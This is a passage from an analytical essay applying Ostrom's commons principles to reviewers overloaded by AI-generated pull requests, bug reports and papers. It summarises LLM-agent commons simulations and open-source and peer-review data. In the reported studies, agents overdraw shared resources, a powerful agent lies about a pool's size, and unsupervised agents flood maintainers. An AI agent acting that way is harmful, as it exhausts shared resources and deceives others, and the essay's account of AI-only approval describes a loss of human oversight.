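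These experiments bear most directly on monitoring the resource, which Cox and colleagues separated from monitoring the users. Nobody knows how many submissions a pool of reviewers can take before review stops being substantive, or whether quality falls suddenly. If it does, a rough estimate of the threshold may not be enough to make firms limit their submissions, and changing the firms' payoffs may protect reviewers better. Barrett and Dannenberg reached the same conclusion about climate change and recommended measures like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

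### Agents that write their own laws

Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. The starting point was GovSim, a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and co-authors in which agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. Most groups failed to preserve it. As in many laboratory games, the experimenters set the rules, so the agents could discuss restraint but not enact laws. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a version called GovSim-SelfGovern in which agents could enact laws.

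Five agents fish in one lake for up to twelve rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven fish a round, can draw on savings if it catches fewer, and leaves the game for good if its savings run out. After fishing, the agents talk, and any of them may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents, add to or spend from a common treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the lake and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority applies automatically in every later round.

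Rehm compared these groups with others that could talk but not legislate, so the comparison isolates collective choice more cleanly than Ostrom's experiments with talk do. The five members of each group ran on copies of the same model. Rehm used eight models, two each from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families, and ran each model five times per condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition. A community counted as surviving if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the members had voted someone out.

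In the first setting, the lake could yield 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35. Without laws, 52.5 per cent of communities survived, compared with 75 per cent with laws. In 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, only one community survived, and in 12 of those it was the one with laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such tests, which makes a chance result more likely, and the standard correction raises p to .211, far from conventional significance. The improvement is plausible and appeared in five of the eight models, but 40 pairs are too few to establish that it is real.

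When fish were scarcer, even this uncertain benefit disappeared. In a second setting, the lake's capacity declined, and total supply over the game only just matched what the agents needed. Five per cent of communities survived, with or without laws. In a third setting, the lake eventually yielded 28 fish a round for agents that needed 35, so some agents had to leave or starve unless the group had other resources. One in 40 communities survived with laws, and none survived without them.

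The agents could think of laws that would have saved some members, but they did not pass them. Across the three settings, they approved 35 per cent of proposals to cap catches, but only 1.6 per cent of proposals to immediately remove a member named on the ballot, which were the second most common kind. Rehm then took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. When the ballot showed who would be removed at once, 8 per cent of votes were in favour, compared with 55 per cent when the same removal would happen only in some later crisis and the ballot named nobody. Most voters described the removal in their own words, so few can have missed it.

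Two changes helped under the worst scarcity. When Rehm let the models reason at length before acting, 27.5 per cent of communities survived, all by removing members. When he gave communities a treasury of 100 units at the start, the same share survived, but nearly all of these kept all five members and passed laws that shared out the money. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15 per cent, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

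Agents that had no laws to vote on also failed when resources were scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that partly refilled each round. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, and none could talk to the others or see what they took. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand exceeded that rate by 10 or 20 per cent, they overdrew the reserve and later ran short themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, so they liken the agents they tested to impatient optimisers.

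The worst scarcity in Rehm's game partly resembles the fixed quota described earlier, where demand on 200 reviews a week kept doubling. In both, restraint by everyone is no longer enough, so a group has to decide who goes without, and those who would lose are among the voters. A delayed review is much milder than removal from the game, so firms might vote for a quota that Rehm's agents would have rejected. His treasury suggests that such votes could be made easier by compensating the losers, as the Montreal Protocol's fund compensated poorer countries.

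### Norms, leaders and kings

In GovSim-SelfGovern, agents had a clear view of their situation and enforcement was automatic. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) removes both features. Its agents are not told how a harvest turns into a payoff and have to infer it from what happens to them and their peers. Each can give up some of its own payoff to punish a peer. At the end of a round, every agent proposes a norm in ordinary language, such as a limit on fishing, and the group votes on which to adopt. The agents then judge who has broken it. The simulation combines monitoring, sanctions and collective choice, as the villages Ostrom studied did.

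Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with ten simple agents that follow fixed formulas. Cooperation faded when they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, as it does among people when punishment ends. When they replaced the formulas with language models, the models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation and formed norms. A result from one model may therefore not hold for another, let alone for people.

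Agents in that simulation could also learn from peers who earned more, which may spread good norms or bad ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested copying without punishment or communication. Three models wrote strategies for public-goods, threshold and common-pool games, with instructions to serve either the group or themselves. The 512 simulated users then tended to switch to the model and instruction that had earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the players jointly earned little. Han and colleagues' race model relied on the same kind of copying and had a similar result.

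All these agents had equal rights to the resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power than the others, following an earlier experiment with people by James Cox, Ostrom and Walker. The agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round's withdrawals, up to its original size. An agent that withdraws $3 receives $1, but if it leaves the $3 in the pool, each of the four agents receives 75 cents. A "boss" has the same withdrawal limit as the others but moves last and sees what they took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that is left.

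Borah reports detailed results for six models, with five runs each. When the agents were equals, five of the six models preserved the pool for all twelve rounds in every run. Under a boss, the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by an average of 53 per cent, although the boss could take no more than anyone else. Under a king it fell by 77 per cent, and by 87 per cent if the king could also lie about the size of the pool. The models again differed widely. Under a truthful king, the pool survived every run with GPT-4o and none with GPT-5. Across all eleven models in the study, the more the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

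A king's position in the simulation conflicts with two of Ostrom's principles, because his rights do not match his contribution and he is not bound by any limit that the others helped to set. A developer with far more releases than its rivals could hold a similar position in a market for outside evaluation. The boss, who gains an advantage by seeing what others do and acting last, is perhaps the more useful warning, because a formal quota that treats everyone alike would not prevent that advantage.

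Leadership can also help. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents in a GovSim-type commons elect a leader each round from candidates with competing plans. Groups with elected leaders lasted 129 per cent longer on average and scored 55 per cent higher on a measure of joint welfare. The leaders set an agenda and reported on the harvest, but they had no right to more than their share, and the voters could replace them. Faulkner and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment does not show whether the vote, the plan or the report mattered most.

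### What the games can say about firms

The most obvious objection to the experiments with people is that the players were students who stood to win or lose a few euros. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that researchers have since run similar experiments with people who make their living from a common pool, and Janssen and colleagues report that the effect of communication has been found in both laboratory and field experiments. But company managers, unlike a fisher in an experiment, decide on behalf of shareholders and can lose their jobs for giving up revenue.

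That difference probably matters most for punishment. Fehr and Gächter's students paid to punish strangers because free-riding made them angry. A manager may feel the same anger but would have to explain to the board why the firm spent money to punish a competitor it will never deal with again. Companies are therefore likely to do less unpaid policing than students, so a scheme for sharing reviewers would have to pay its monitors, as Törbel did when it let an official keep half of every fine. The benefits of talk may carry over better, because companies can understand a shared problem and agree on a common standard without such feelings, although competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

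Secrecy is a more serious difference. Players in the punishment experiments learned exactly what each of the others had contributed, at no cost. Groups that could talk but had only a limited view of each other's actions found it harder to develop effective arrangements. A firm can hide how little it checks, and the penalty needed to deter a breach grows quickly as the chance of detection falls, as the ten-firm example showed. None of these experiments tests a group whose members can hide for years most of what they do.

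The experiments with people also leave out growing demand. The students played the same game for an hour or two, with the same payoffs in every round. The simulations by Rehm and by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how much a resource could supply relative to what its users needed. Agents in both could also suffer lasting losses, and Rehm's could be eliminated, which makes their situation closer than the students' to that of a firm at risk of bankruptcy.

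Simulated agents are nevertheless weak evidence about how people or firms behave. Under fatal scarcity, Rehm's agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading one sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after reading one about self-interest. People also respond to framing, but if a single sentence can reverse a result, the result reflects the prompt more than any settled disposition. Gupta and colleagues also point out that language models were trained on a great deal of text about such games, so an agent that cooperates may be repeating an answer from that text.

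Communication helped in both kinds of experiment. Nothing helped the students more reliably, and Piatti and co-authors found it critical in the GovSim groups that survived. People and agents seem to differ on punishment. People punish readily, sometimes too readily, while Rehm's agents were reluctant to remove a named member and became even more reluctant when told that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. The difference may come from the severity of the penalty, since the students took money from each other and the agents voted on exile. Nobody has yet given people and agents the same set of graduated sanctions in the same game.

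The simulations are direct evidence on one question, which is how AI agents use shared resources. Firms increasingly let agents send out work and requests without approving each one, and those agents draw on shared resources themselves. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers, programs that collect training data, which competed so aggressively for material on small code-hosting sites that some went down. An agreement between firms about shared reviewers would therefore have to cover the instructions they give their agents, because an agent told only to serve its user may take as much of the reviewers' time as it can get.

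## Software and scientific reviewers under AI-generated load

AI agents and the people who run them already draw on a shared pool of reviewers, the maintainers of open-source software. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program by opening a pull request, usually on the hosting site GitHub. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads the request and either merges the change or closes the request. AI tools can produce a plausible request in minutes, and developers call the worthless ones "AI slop".

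### How much the load has grown

Much of the evidence on this load comes from reviewers themselves. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. People who run projects with more than 50 contributors put the share at close to a third and now worry more about burnout than about code quality. These estimates are impressions, and they combine low-quality work with AI-written work that may be good.

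Andrew Lamb, a maintainer of the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The backlog grew at least partly because more requests were arriving. The number of accounts opening their first request each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened twelve requests in under three hours. Based on such patterns, Lamb believes that most of the new requests came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human checking, though he cannot see how contributors wrote their code.

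Averages over many projects look less dramatic, at least for 2025. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, used data from 2023 and 2024 to predict how many pull requests 294 widely used projects would receive in 2025. The projects received 6.8 per cent more than predicted, or about 520 extra requests a week across all the projects and fewer than two per project. Growth was very uneven. Kibana, a data visualisation tool, went from 364 requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

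Complaints rose sharply after that. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a term such as "slop" in the title or label. Removing false matches left 1,786 requests, of which maintainers merged only 11. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. Only 76 projects had any of these requests, and two of them supplied about 42 per cent of the total. The count is a lower bound, because many projects may deal with slop without labelling it. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop".

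The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software firm from January 2024 to April 2026, using the firm's records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were opening 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

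| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A written comment is a rough sign of substantive review, since a reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting. Applied to a volume that had tripled, the shares imply that the number of requests with a commented review rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The volume of requests grew faster than the reviewers' time, as in the throughput condition, and each request received less scrutiny on average. These reviewers were the firm's employees, so the pool was not a commons.

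The evidence from public projects run by AI developers is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open repositories of 224 organisations. Throughout the period, another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for most of it.

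### Ostrom's principles in a software project

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, argue that AI slop is a tragedy of the commons. Contributors who submit generated code without checking it finish sooner and raise their contribution counts, but they leave reviewers to check the code or maintainers to trace its faults later. Their evidence is an earlier study of 1,154 posts from 15 online discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One post described six reviewers facing 30 pull requests a day. People who use that phrase are probably annoyed already, so the posts show how the burden arises but not how common it is.

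Baltes and colleagues then turn each of Ostrom's eight principles into proposals for software projects. Projects have also been writing their own rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. They also traced the history of 92 separate policy files. Projects had created 8 of these in 2025 and 84 in 2026. They had already revised half of them, whereas the fishers of Mawelle were not free to change their rules.

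GitHub provides the tools for enforcement. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026), GitHub let maintainers switch off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators in February 2026. In June it added a limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open, and then let projects restrict issues (reports of problems) to collaborators as well. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could set one limit for all its projects.

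| Principle | What Baltes and colleagues propose | Rules and tools already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Authors must say which AI tools they used, what they checked and how they tested it | Some projects' bots close requests that lack proof of testing |
| Rules that fit | Risky changes need more evidence, and all code does when reviewers are short of time | Each project chooses its own limit on open requests |
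| Collective choice | Contributors and reviewers write the requirements together, and either can propose changes | DataFusion set its limit after a community discussion |
| Monitoring | Tools show the evidence beside the code and check whether the tests can catch errors | GitHub can require named reviewers and passing checks before a merge |
| Graduated sanctions | Maintainers return incomplete work, then limit open requests or revoke merge rights | Projects mostly close requests and ban users |
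| Conflict resolution | Reviewers can ask for an explanation in person, and authors can appeal to a designated maintainer | Some bots invite authors to resubmit |
| Right to organise | Platforms, employers and companies that use the software support a project's rules | GitHub has added controls for maintainers since February 2026 |
| Nested institutions | Foundations collect measurements, and tool makers, employers and teachers act on them | Organisations can set one limit for all their projects |

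The boundary in the first row sets what a submission must contain, whereas Ostrom's sets who may use a resource. The change makes sense for projects that want help from strangers, but an AI system can generate evidence as easily as code. A generated test may share the mistaken assumptions of the program it tests, and so pass when it should fail. Baltes and colleagues therefore want tools to run the test for a bug fix on the old code as well, where a sound test should fail. They would ask everyone for the same evidence, because nobody can verify a claim about AI use. That seems wise, since Raskin and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9 per cent of the flagged requests, and in another 1.6 per cent after a maintainer asked.

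Limits on open requests are closer to a quota on a pasture. Under the rule in GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), an outsider who reaches the limit must close a request, or see one merged, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. DataFusion set its limit at three, while the project behind GRASS, a mapping program, chose 20. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explains that he wanted the GRASS limit to stop a single user from swamping the project but not bother existing collaborators. GitHub allows any number from 1 to 1,000, so projects can suit the limit to local conditions, as Ostrom observed among Spanish irrigation districts.

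But the limit applies to each account, and nothing limits the number of accounts. If 200 outside accounts may each have three requests open, the queue can reach 600, and if the number of accounts triples, it can reach 1,800. Mawelle's fair sequence of nets had the same weakness, because it did not limit the number of nets.

Contributors can also take their pull requests elsewhere. Lamb saw several accounts that had sent requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days. GitHub acknowledges in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a limit in one repository does nothing about someone who opens requests across hundreds, and says it is still exploring controls across repositories. Ostrom's eighth principle addresses this kind of problem. An organisation-wide limit covers only that organisation's projects, and the contributor may next target a project that belongs to someone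 else.

In practice, sanctions are blunter than the gentle first steps that Baltes and colleagues recommend. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies they studied. Closing requests aggressively made up 48 per cent, banning or blocking users 21 per cent, and refusing fully autonomous agents 14 per cent. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, half of the unmerged requests were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the flagged requests, more than they attributed to any single reason, although two projects account for most of the 439.

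This bluntness may suit the offenders better than Ostrom's principle does. Mild penalties suit a neighbour who will need the others' goodwill again. Someone who sends code to 20 projects in a month to improve his job prospects does not depend on any one of them, and a polite reminder takes up a maintainer's time. A penalty that followed the offender from project to project would have more force. GitHub does something similar in its programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its products. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, an ineligible report may lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive such reports.

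Dispute procedures like those Baltes and colleagues suggest are rare in practice. Authors protested the closure of their requests in only 4 per cent of the cases that Raskin and colleagues examined. Nearly all the closures may have been justified, authors who had spent five minutes on a request may have seen no point in arguing, or honest beginners may have given up.

### What the new rules have changed so far

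There is little good before-and-after data on these rules. GitHub supports its limits with testimonials, including one from an AutoGPT maintainer who says the limit has made people want to review pull requests again. Such reports matter in a system that depends on goodwill, but GitHub's post gives no figures on review time, depth or errors before and after a project adopted a limit.

DataFusion offers the clearest measured improvement. The project used to test every contributor's code on computing capacity shared with the rest of the Apache Software Foundation. On some days in the autumn of 2026, those tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved them to the contributors' own GitHub accounts, and the wait fell to minutes. In Ostrom's terms, the people who create the load now supply the capacity, much as villagers in Törbel who owned more cattle owed more labour. A project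 can shift machine time onto contributors, but not the attention required from a maintainer who understands the program.

The record is weaker for human attention. By December 2026 DataFusion had limited open requests, banned unsupervised agents and adopted a policy of closing neglected requests, but the number of open requests was still climbing. It might have climbed faster without these rules. Lamb also reports that insisting on clarity improved some changes, including one that shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before he and his colleagues merged it. He picked these examples to make his point, and each took a maintainer several rounds of review.

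Some second-hand evidence on written policies comes from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which cites research by Chen and co-authors. They found more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review in projects that had adopted an explicit AI policy. The policy may not be the cause, because projects with energetic maintainers may be more likely both to write a policy and to discuss code at length. Baltes and colleagues ask projects to measure review effort, rework and later defects before and after they adopt new rules. Until some do, the software evidence shows that communities can write rules quickly, but not that those rules preserve substantive review.

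### Who pays for the protection

Maintainers save time partly by spending less of it on contributions from strangers. Lamb used to put newcomers first, because DataFusion needed programmers and he regarded teaching them as an investment in the community. His *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) announced different priorities. He now favours pull requests from people who use the software, from previous contributors, and from accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, as well as requests that other contributors have approved. He acknowledges that newcomers without a record will find it hard to build one, but trusts that motivated people will manage.

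He justifies the change by arguing that the old practice was unfair to long-standing contributors, who often waited weeks for a review because requests from strangers took so much of his time. Törbel's villagers also put members before newcomers, but they wanted to keep most outsiders out, whereas an open-source project needs some outsiders to become its next maintainers.

The figures from Afroz and colleagues suggest that strangers already fare worse. In 2025 maintainers merged about 40 per cent of requests from people who contributed only once to a project, compared with the roughly 50 per cent predicted from earlier years. For regular contributors the shortfall was much smaller, at around 3 per cent of the predicted rate. It is unclear from the data whether the requests got worse or maintainers got stricter. The data also predate most of the policies and all of GitHub's new limits.

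Honest beginners also risk having their own work mistaken for AI-written code, because maintainers cannot reliably tell the two apart. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers flagged or closed 117 requests because they looked AI-generated and 82 because of the contributor's profile. Nobody knows how many of those contributors had written the code themselves. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people with experience of code review how they judged such requests. They favoured visible participation, such as explaining the change and responding to questions, over reputation alone. That would be fairer to a beginner with an empty profile, but it takes more of the reviewer's time than judging by profile.

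Projects may lose little code at first by turning beginners away. Rahman and colleagues cite older research in which casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular projects but produced less than 2 per cent of the changes. They also cite a survey in which about 30 per cent of people whose requests had failed said this had discouraged them. The larger loss would come later, if fewer beginners stay long enough to learn to review. Projects seem aware of this, as Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that AI policies try to preserve ways for newcomers to learn as well as to protect maintainers' attention.

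### curl and the end of its bounty

For six years the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, paid people who found security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, about one report in six used to be valid, but AI-generated reports pushed the rate down to one in twenty or thirty. False reports take a lot of work to reject, because someone has to show that a plausible flaw does not exist.

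In January 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments and stopped taking reports through HackerOne. He hoped this would remove the reason for sending slop and that the best researchers would keep reporting anyway. The replacement channels, email and GitHub, worked less well than he had expected, so about a month later curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By April, Help Net Security reports, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem. The project was receiving more and better reports, though people had used AI to help write almost all the good ones. The share of reports that identified real flaws was higher than in 2024.

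Stenberg also predicted in April that this stream of good reports would overload maintainers further. According to Baltes and colleagues, he reported in October that invented flaws had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports were still arriving in large numbers, and many ran to hundreds of repetitive lines. He does not call these reports slop, because the flaws are real, but Baltes and colleagues apply the word to the padding because it adds reading without helping the reviewer judge the finding.

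Stenberg dates the change from curl's return to HackerOne without rewards. That timing suggests that ending the payments helped, since people no longer had a reason to send thirty reports in the hope of being paid for one. But removing a reward should reduce the number of reports, and the number went up. Better AI tools explain the increase more easily, because they let more people find real flaws. Better tools alone probably did not drive out the junk, because in May GitHub's reward programme was still receiving many reports that did not show the flaw could be exploited. New rules played at most a small part at curl, which returned to the same platform it had left, though HackerOne and its competitors were adding their own filters at the time. Most likely, the end of the bounty removed most of the junk and better tools brought in the good reports, but this is uncertain because the evidence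 comes from one project where several things changed within a few months.

The October complaint matters more for the commons than the January one. Evidence requirements, reputation scores and the removal of rewards discourage bad submissions, but they don't help much when the submissions are good. Someone still has to confirm each real flaw, fix it and release the fix. Naito expected this follow-up work to grow as AI output improved. The Linux kernel has a related problem. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that different people were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs to the project's security list. Software can group duplicates and a project can demand short reports, but maintainers still have to decide which real flaws will wait.

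### Whether AI reviewers will end the shortage

Many developers expect AI to solve the problem it has created. An AI system that can write code can also read it, and a project can add AI reviewers far faster than it can train people. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or to look for errors in its logic. Respondents who use AI said it cuts their review time by more than 40 per cent.

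On those figures, review capacity would grow slightly less than demand. A 40 per cent saving lets a reviewer handle about 1.7 times as many requests in the same hours. Respondents said that AI roughly halves the time they spend writing code. If they used the saved time to write more, twice as many requests would arrive, and reviewers would need 20 per cent more hours. If AI halved review time too, reviewers could keep up with existing contributors, but not with new ones as well. The savings are also self-reported, and respondents said they shrink as the work gets harder. On the most complex tasks, about one developer in five said that AI slowed them down.

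The company that He and colleagues studied is better evidence for the optimists. AI review there grew from covering a fifth of pull requests to more than four-fifths, while many more requests received no human review. If human reviewers would have caught serious errors in those requests, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the code people had been approving did not need human review.

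He and colleagues interpret their result more cautiously, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counting undone changes detects only faults that somebody notices and chooses to reverse, and misses security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain over the years. The company's label for AI-written requests may also have favoured safer changes. Human attention remained scarce there too. After the June 2025 target, AI-written requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

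Baltes and colleagues reply that people must also check AI reviews. GitHub warns that its review tool misses real problems and reports false ones, so a person has to verify each comment, which can take longer than reviewing the change unaided. A review tool may also repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code. Baltes and colleagues would therefore use AI for jobs whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or comparing an author's claims with test results. They would let a tool act alone only after a project had measured its error rate and found it acceptable. They argue that total review time will grow with the number of contributions as long as a person must approve some part of each one.

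That last argument is correct but limited. If AI review cut the human part from an hour to a minute, reviewers could handle sixty times as many requests in a day, which could be enough for years in a field where volume grows slowly. But it matters more whether that minute would still be substantive review. Lamb says maintainers increasingly approve code solely because an AI agent has approved it, and that the quality of the code suffers. This is his own experience, but data from He and colleagues show the same trend towards approval without comment. An organisation could end the shortage by no longer requiring human review. That may be sensible for corrections to documentation, but for changes to login or payment code it would mean giving up human oversight.

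Practitioners are divided about AI reviewers. In a survey of 229 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automated tests, which reject code that fails a fixed check, but only 48 per cent said they were likely to use AI reviewers as a first filter. Volunteers may also have practical reasons to prefer tests, because Afroz and colleagues judged from their interviews with maintainers that AI reviewers take much more effort to introduce.

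### Peer review in science

Scientific journals and conferences depend on the same kind of scarce labour, and they were overloaded before language models became common. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) cites a 47 per cent rise in the volume of scientific publishing between 2016 and 2022. Reviewers also accept fewer review invitations. AI now makes papers quicker to write, and reviewers use it too. One study cited in the paper found substantial AI involvement in 6.5 to 16.9 per cent of reviews at AI conferences. Peer review was unreliable even before that. In a 2014 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, two committees judged some of the same papers, and one rejected 57 per cent of those the other had accepted.

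Some scientific outlets have adopted limits like GitHub's. arXiv's monthly cap on submissions restrains prolific authors but does nothing about a growing number of authors. People who write papers are usually qualified to review them, so several large conferences expect authors to review in return for submitting. If each paper needs three reviews, the system stays in balance when each paper's authors together supply three. This remedy suits software less well, because strangers who send code to DataFusion seldom know the program well enough to judge anyone else's changes.

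Farooq and Iqbal would turn this duty into a currency. Researchers would earn credits for good reviews and spend them on submissions, and the price of a submission would change each month:

next price = current price + γ × (demand for reviews − reviews supplied)

The constant γ sets how strongly the price reacts. Suppose a submission costs 3 credits, γ is 0.001, and authors need 3,000 reviews in a month but reviewers complete only 2,500. The price rises to 3.5 credits. Unlike a fixed quota, this system lets the volume of work grow, but authors who want to submit more must first review more. First-time authors would start with some credits, and people returning from a career break could apply for a waiver.

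The scheme is a proposal, and Farooq and Iqbal call for simulations and a workshop trial before any wider use. As designed, it meets several of Ostrom's principles, especially the matching of benefits to contributions. Its weak point is the quality of the reviews, because a researcher could earn credits with AI-written ones, and Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that detecting such text is unreliable. They would have authors rate the reviews they receive, software check each review against the paper, and people audit a random tenth of the software's verdicts. If AI-written reviews passed those checks, the price mechanism would respond to the larger supply of reviews by letting in more papers, although no more people were reading them.

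## Studies of how reviewers gain and lose skill

For there to be competent reviewers in ten years, somebody has to train them and keep them in practice. This is the provision side of the commons, and rationing reviewers' time does not address it. Employers may stop training beginners once AI can do beginners' work, and people who already know the work may get worse at it by relying on AI.

### Why a firm trains someone who may leave

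The economist Gary Becker argued that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills, which are as useful to a rival as to the firm that taught them. Suppose a firm spends 100 to train a reviewer, who is then worth 160 more than her wages to whoever employs her. If a rival has a 50% chance of hiring her as soon as she finishes, the firm can expect only 80 back, so it won't train her, even though firms as a group would gain 60.

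Firms do train beginners, however. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains that beginners cover the cost of their training by doing routine work. A first-year associate at a law firm accepts lower wages in return for learning the job, while the firm can bill her contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour. The firm can therefore recover the cost of training her before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, she has little other work that would cover that cost.

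Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out how far AI can advance before this bargain is at risk. They take the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

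A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Assume that a trainee works unpaid and stays only if finishing is worth at least as much to him as leaving with what he already knows. The firm then gains most by teaching him just fast enough to keep him. At that pace, his output grows at r, the yearly rate at which both sides discount future earnings, and reaches the expert's level, Y, after T years. His output therefore starts at Ye^(−rT), and his work during training has a present value of YTe^(−rT) to the firm. That value is greatest when T is 1/r, so his output grows by a factor of e during training.

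With r at 20 per cent, the best training period is five years, and it earns the firm the equivalent of 1.8 years of an expert's output. If AI can do everything below two-thirds of the expert's level, the trainee has to start there. Training then lasts two years and earns the firm 1.35 years of expert output. If AI reaches 90 per cent of the expert's level, training lasts about six months and earns less than half a year's output, which may not cover the cost of teaching.

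AI can also make experts more productive. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the result as a race between a rising floor, which is what AI produces alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what experts produce with AI. A firm could estimate its own position by comparing the two. Training reviewers may remain profitable where only an expert can catch costly errors.

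Even if firms keep hiring novices, the novices may learn from worse teachers. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models skills that people can learn only by working beside an expert. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. Some novices move to weaker experts and later pass on what they learned there. Output rises immediately, but expertise grows more slowly. The novices would pay for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and cannot borrow because a lender could not repossess their skill.

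The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they expand their work and take on more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) points out that the damage could take years to appear, because a firm that hires fewer juniors today will have fewer senior staff later.

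### Learning with an AI assistant

Beginners who do find jobs now often learn with AI at hand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this affects learning. The study gave 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts, all of which a person needs to supervise AI-written code.

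The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors.

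Results within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
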